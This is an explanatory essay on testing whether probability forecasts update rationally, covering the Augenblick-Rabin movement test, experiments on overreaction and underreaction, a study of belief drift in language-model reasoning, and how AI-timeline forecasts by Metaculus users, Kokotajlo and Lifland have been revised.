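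### What one path can show

Take an invented forecast that swings between 55% and 85%, like FiveThirtyEight's in 2016, for a candidate who then loses.

| Forecast | 70% | 55% | 85% | 55% | 85% | 70% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared change | | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.49 |
| Trader's profit so far | $0 | $0 | $0.09 | $0.18 | $0.27 | $0.315 | $0.315 |

Total movement is 0.805, almost four times the expected 0.21, and the trader has made 31.5 cents. This is weaker evidence against the forecaster than it looks, because 0.49 of the movement comes from the result, which the forecaster had given a 30% chance. If the candidate had won, the total would have been 0.405.

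Markov's inequality limits how often this much movement can occur. Because movement is never negative, the chance that it reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level. A rational forecaster who starts at 70% therefore has at most a 0.21/0.805 chance, or 26%, of moving this much or more, which is far too high to reject the hypothesis that the forecaster is rational. Multiplying the separate bounds on each large swing gives at most about 9% for the moves to 55%, 85%, 55% and 85%, but this is weaker evidence against the forecaster than it seems because we picked those levels after seeing the path.

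Markov's limit holds for every model and every body of private evidence, so a forecaster can't explain away extreme movement by citing a hidden model or private information. But the movement has to be very large. Augenblick and Rabin derive a tighter limit for large movements, and even under that limit, a forecast starting at 70% would need total movement of about 2.5 to be rejected at the 5% level. If the candidate ended up losing, that would take about 22 swings between 55% and 85%.

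A single series can never show that a forecast moves too little, because a candidate may pull ahead so gradually that the squared changes add up to almost zero. The limit also doesn't apply to forecasts of quantities such as growth rates or dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any path of such forecasts, however volatile, could be highly likely if a rare and enormous outcome were possible. To test these forecasts, the forecaster must also report a variance, and the expected fall in that variance replaces p(1 − p).

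### Pooling many forecasts

The test becomes useful when someone has many forecasts. They can subtract uncertainty reduction from movement at each step and check whether the average result differs significantly from zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise doing this only if total movement is at least 3, which we would expect a rational forecaster to reach after about 15 resolved questions that started at 70%. Dividing total movement by total uncertainty reduction measures the excess movement. For example, a ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement.

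At each step, the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − q), where p is the forecast before the revision and q is the forecast after it. The difference is positive when a forecast above 50% falls or one below 50% rises, so the test checks for a general drift back towards 50%. Regressing each revision on the previous one tests for a different pattern and can miss this drift. In simulations with 100 series from forecasters who gave new evidence 20% too much weight, the movement test detected the problem 62% of the time and the regression 14%. The regression may do better if forecasters overreact and then correct themselves in the next revision.

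The movement test can't detect any error in a move that starts at exactly 50%, and in the simulations it almost never identified forecasters who updated correctly from a wrong starting probability. Random errors in the stated probabilities also inflate movement, although Augenblick and Rabin found that modest errors had little effect.

They applied the test to three datasets. In the first, about 3,400 volunteers made nearly 600,000 forecasts of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% too much. Random error could explain this only if its standard deviation were about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which is implausibly large. Excess movement also seemed to be a personal trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between their excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71. The researchers paid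 the volunteers for taking part but not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

The second set came from the baseball site Fangraphs, which estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. Across 11,753 games, its probabilities moved about 7% too little. Fangraphs calculates them from past games in similar situations. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the error may arise because Fangraphs uses a detail at one moment and drops it at the next, or because baseball has changed since those games were played. They note that its forecasts are still well calibrated.

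Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, in more than 280,000 sporting events, came closest to the rule. They moved 4.6% too much, or only 1.2% once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. If individual traders overreact, the market seems to cancel out most of their overreaction.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

An average close to the rule can hide errors in both directions. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely it was to have come from each deck. When the decks were almost alike, the card was weak evidence, but people reacted as if it were twice as informative as it was. When the decks were very different, they reacted too little. In a 2023 draft, Augenblick and colleagues estimated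 that people switched from overreacting to underreacting when a card pointed to the right deck about 64% of the time.

Their explanation is that people usually know which way the evidence points but not how strong it is, so they treat it all as moderately strong. Basketball fans did the same when estimating a team's chance of winning, overreacting to baskets in the first quarter and underreacting to those in the fourth.

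Augenblick and colleagues then used the movement test on sports betting and on about 20 years of prices for stock-index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news revealed little about it. Closer to the outcome, they moved too little. In the options market, the excess had disappeared or reversed by the last two weeks. Anyone testing a set of forecasts should therefore split it by time to resolution, because too much movement early can cancel out too little movement later.

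He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to AI in *Martingale Score*. They had six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason through forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. Another model read the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported each answer, from 0 to 1. The researchers treated this rating as the model's belief and regressed each change in it on its previous value. A rational reasoner's slope would be zero. When models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, so beliefs that started high tended to rise further and those that started low tended to fall. This is roughly the opposite of the volunteers' drift back towards 50%.

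The effect was small on forecasting questions, where the average slope was 0.037. A belief that started ten points higher rose by about 0.4 points more per step of reasoning. Forecasts tended to be less accurate when the slope was steeper. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

Random errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain the positive slopes, since noise pushes such slopes down. A consistent error could explain them, for instance if the rating model mistook a cautious opening for real doubt. He and colleagues found that other models and two human raters largely agreed with its ratings, but they might all have made the same mistake. The models tested in the study are also well behind those in use at the end of 2026.

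## Checking how AI timelines have been updated

An AI timeline is a forecast, ideally a full probability distribution, of when AI will reach a defined level of capability. You can check how someone has updated one by tracking the probability they give to AI reaching a particular milestone by a particular deadline, such as a 40% chance by the end of 2035. As long as the definition of the milestone doesn't change, that probability and the mean date should both behave like martingales. But most people publish the median date, by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached the milestone, and a rational forecaster's median can drift predictably.

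### Why a date can move without any mistake

Suppose a forecaster puts 40% on AGI (artificial general intelligence) arriving in 2030 and 60% on 2050, so the median is 2050. If the forecaster will learn next year which date is right, the median has a 60% chance of staying at 2050 and a 40% chance of dropping to 2030. Its expected value next year is (0.4 × 2030) + (0.6 × 2050) = 2042, which equals today's mean but is eight years earlier than today's median. The probability of AGI by 2040 has no such drift. It is 40% today, and its expected value next year is also 40%, because it has a 40% chance of rising to 100% and a 60% chance of falling to 0%.

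Many AI timelines have the opposite shape, with a long tail of late dates that makes the mean later than the median, so their medians should drift later on average. The mean avoids this problem but is very sensitive to the tail. Moving 5% of the probability from 2050 to 2200 makes the mean 7.5 years later, and a forecast that gives any chance to "never" has no finite mean. It is therefore usually best to track the probability of arrival by a fixed deadline.

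Time passing without AGI can also push forecast dates later. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at every moment, given that it hasn't arrived yet, and the mean wait is ten years. After a year without AGI, the mean wait is still ten years, so the mean date is now a year later. The chance of this is about 90%. In the other 10% of cases, AGI arrives during the year and the date moves about nine and a half years earlier, so the average change is zero.

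More generally, let p be the chance of arrival during the coming year. If the year passes without AGI, the mean date moves later by

p/(1 − p) × (current mean date − mean date if AGI arrives this year)

If a forecaster expects AGI in ten years on average but gives it only a 3% chance of arriving this year, a year without AGI should move the expected arrival date back by about 0.3 years. The absence of AGI therefore justifies a slip of a full year per year only if the forecaster thought AGI could easily have come already.

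Every AGI timeline we can check today comes from a world where AGI has not arrived. The records therefore include gradual shifts towards later dates, but none of the sudden drops at AGI's arrival that would have balanced them. We should expect some drift towards later dates as a result, but the fact that AGI hasn't arrived can't explain a run of shifts towards earlier dates.

### Yudkowsky's charge against Metaculus

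In April 2022, a Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI moved about five years earlier. Yudkowsky wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian means spending your life watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether Metaculus users would do better if they predicted what their forecast would be in three years. By 12 May, the forecast date had moved earlier by about another five years.

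Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, objected that Yudkowsky was criticising people who publish forecasts that anyone can score, while publishing none himself. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his April remark had implied another fall in the forecast date within three years, and that the fall had come within a month. Another commenter thought this was an easy prediction because the forecast was volatile. They gave an 80% chance to a five-year fall within three years and an 85% chance to a five-year rise. Both later happened. The Metaculus date was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 later.

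A rise of seven years followed by a fall of five looks more like noise or overreaction than sluggish updating. Yudkowsky's suggestion of forecasting the forecast would still be a good test if people wrote down the *average* value they expected the forecast to have later. Someone who predicts that Metaculus's probability of AGI by 2040 will be ten points higher next year, and is right on average over many such questions, has found predictable drift. Predicting only that the date will fall at some point is not enough to show drift.

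The commenters also disagreed about whether the evidence in 2022 was new. One suggested that the program AlphaGo's 2016 win over a top Go player had already convinced Yudkowsky that deep learning worked, while Metaculus users waited for the models of 2022. One of those models was Gato, a single DeepMind system that could play games and handle language. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought Metaculus users should have updated earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published.

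But David Johnston, one of the question's forecasters, had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine those abilities in one system. After Gato did so, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. Gato was important evidence on that question, even if it revealed little about AI in general.

### What a steady rise is worth

Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2040 goes from 20% to 25%, 31%, 38% and 46% in successive years. The forecaster seems to be catching up slowly with something they should have seen at the start. But by the bound on large swings, a rational forecaster at 20% has up to a 20/46, or 43%, chance of reaching 46%. Splitting the rise into steps doesn't make it more suspicious under this bound, because the limits on the separate steps multiply to the same figure:

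20/25 × 25/31 × 31/38 × 38/46 = 20/46

The tests suggest different problems. The revisions are 5, 6, 7 and 8 percentage points, so a Nordhaus regression without an intercept gives a slope of 1.16, which suggests the forecast was updated too slowly. The movement test suggests it moved too much, because it went towards 50% and so became more uncertain. One unfinished series isn't enough to tell which test is right.

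A run like this is still some evidence of sluggishness. If sluggish forecasters produce such runs twice as often as rational ones, someone who started at even odds should now favour sluggishness by two to one. Those odds are enough to justify examining the forecaster's other questions.

### Two forecasters' records

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland compiled both forecasters' past medians for AGI in the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The group now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row below applies the shift of about 1.5 years reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

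| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
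| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both records contain runs and reversals. Kokotajlo's median fell four times, rose four times and then fell again. Lifland's fell five times, rose twice and fell twice. Kokotajlo would seem to have shortened his timeline too slowly if we looked only at the years up to 2022, and to have lengthened it too slowly if we looked only at 2025.

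Regressing each of Lifland's revisions on the one before, without an intercept, gives a slope of 0.63. This looks like sluggish updating, but about 70% of the slope's numerator comes from one pair of consecutive revisions, the falls of ten and twelve years. The forecasts are also medians, recorded at uneven intervals, and Lifland no longer remembers exactly why two of them changed.

The earliest medians in Kokotajlo's record are rough conversions from probabilities. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that human-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. Lifland converted these into medians of about 2070 and 2050, so a rise of ten percentage points appears as a twenty-year drop in the median. A rational forecaster at 30% has up to a 75% chance of reaching 40% at some point, so the change is unremarkable.

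Kokotajlo's definition of the target also changed. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", and one from November 2023 was for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. He may have meant roughly the same thing each time, but the different definitions could explain part of the apparent change in his forecasts.

The passage of time without AGI explains little of Kokotajlo's later update. Between April 2025 and January 2026, his median date for AGI became about two and a half years later. Suppose he had given AGI a 4% chance of arriving in those nine months and about a 10% chance of arriving in each year around his median. When AGI didn't arrive, his new median would be the date by which he had originally given it a 52% chance of arriving, which is about 0.2 years after his old median. New evidence or further thought must account for the rest.

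Some of that evidence was about how fast AI was improving. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. But Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments for a much larger jump, to about eight hours by August, which did not happen. After talking to Greenblatt that month, Kokotajlo put his median at the end of 2029. A forecaster's timeline can lengthen even when AI improves faster than before, if the forecaster expected it to improve faster still.

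As the AI Futures Project complained, several newspapers compared the group's earlier *most likely* year with a later median, or with its new model's output when every input was set to its median. Two such figures can differ a lot even if the forecaster has not changed their mind.

### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's reasons included results from three new models and a revised version of METR's measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need to complete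 year-long tasks reliably, instead of three-year ones. This last change partly reflects a new view of what the milestone requires, so it is worth recording separately from the new measurements.

In August, the group decided that its forecasts would now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Before that, its members had not agreed on whether to allow for government action that might slow AI down. Leaving out such delays makes a forecast earlier even without any news about AI, so comparisons between forecasts made before and after the change need care.

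A larger revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

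The biggest reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a factor that high by November had been less than 4%, and in the other versions it had been even lower.

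The martingale rule allows a sudden revision after such a surprise. Events that a good forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25, so this one doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was irrational. But it is evidence against the model, and the group is already looking for what went wrong. METR's estimate was also rough, since its researchers would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

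### Many forecasters, one piece of news

Other people also shortened their timelines after the same report, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the direction was right, but that many of them were making up for earlier failures to update, because they should already have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now shortening their timelines too much.

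If the companies' statements were already conclusive, the revisions were predictable. But a forecaster who only partly believed the companies had good reason to revise their forecast when outside researchers confirmed those statements. To show that the revisions were overdue, someone would need to have written down, before the report came out, the average revision they expected it to cause.

The number of people who revised adds little to the case. If n forecasters' revisions all have the same variance and a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as informative as that of

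n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. For twenty forecasters with a correlation of 0.8, that is 20/16.2, or about 1.2. A hundred forecasters would still count as fewer than 1.25. The way to get more evidence is to follow the same people through many different pieces of news.

Forecasters may also revise their timelines because they have thought harder about the same facts. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed their timeline between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then examined their numbers more closely and moved it slightly later. Such a revision is not a response to news, but it violates the martingale property only if the forecaster could have predicted its average direction.

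### Forecast errors and predictable revisions

Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* is largely about revisions that people can foresee. Someone may accept in the abstract that much more capable AI is coming, but become far more worried when they see it up close. Carlsmith argues that people who expect to react this way should take that future worry into account now.

Forecasters can check their own estimates for predictable drift without a long record. Suppose someone thinks powerful AI agents have a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if they arrive by then and 4% if they don't. Their overall estimate today should be (0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 4%) = 12%. If they say 5%, at least one of their numbers is wrong, and they can find that out before 2030.

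Forecast errors are different from predictable revisions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In March 2025, Todd had projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and these projections were also too low.

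These errors don't show that anyone updated badly. If AI progress sped up in a way few people could have foreseen, the same surprise would make nearly everyone's forecasts too low, including those of rational forecasters. To show that forecasters updated badly, we would have to show that they already had information, such as their own past errors, that predicted the new errors.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast from January 2026. Cotra's median forecast for the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leading model. Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative, though the 95% confidence interval for METR's new estimate ran from 5.3 to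 66 hours. Cotra had also underestimated AI capabilities before, which matters more than this one error because a forecaster who keeps erring in the same direction can learn to correct for it.

Forecasters' errors have not always been in the same direction, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses forecasts that were too high, and advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response. Anyone who then lowered all their forecasts for 2026 would probably have made them worse.

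### Steps for checking your own record

1. Write down one milestone, what would count as reaching it, and whether you are assuming that nobody slows AI down. Choose two or three deadlines and record your probability for each every month or quarter, even when it hasn't changed. If you change the definition, start a new series and give forecasts under both definitions once, so that you can see how much the change matters.

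2. Note why each forecast moved: news, the passage of time, further thought, or a corrected mistake. Do this on the day, because you may not remember later.

3. Work out what waiting should have done. If you gave 40% to arrival by the end of 2035, including 5% for 2026, and 2026 passes without it, your new probability should be (40 − 5)/95, or about 37%, before you count any other news.

4. Before an important model release or report, list the likely results and what you would believe after each. Weight those beliefs by their chances. If the average differs from your present forecast, find out which number is wrong and fix it now.

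5. Once you have a few dozen revisions, regress each one on the previous one and check whether the average revision is zero. Include questions that have already resolved, and treat revisions prompted by the same news as one group. AI questions that resolve within a year, such as benchmark scores or company revenues, will give you results much sooner than AGI will.

6. Keep forecast errors in a separate column. If they keep falling on the same side, check whether the earlier ones would have helped you predict the later ones. If so, make a small correction and test it on forecasts you haven't yet made.
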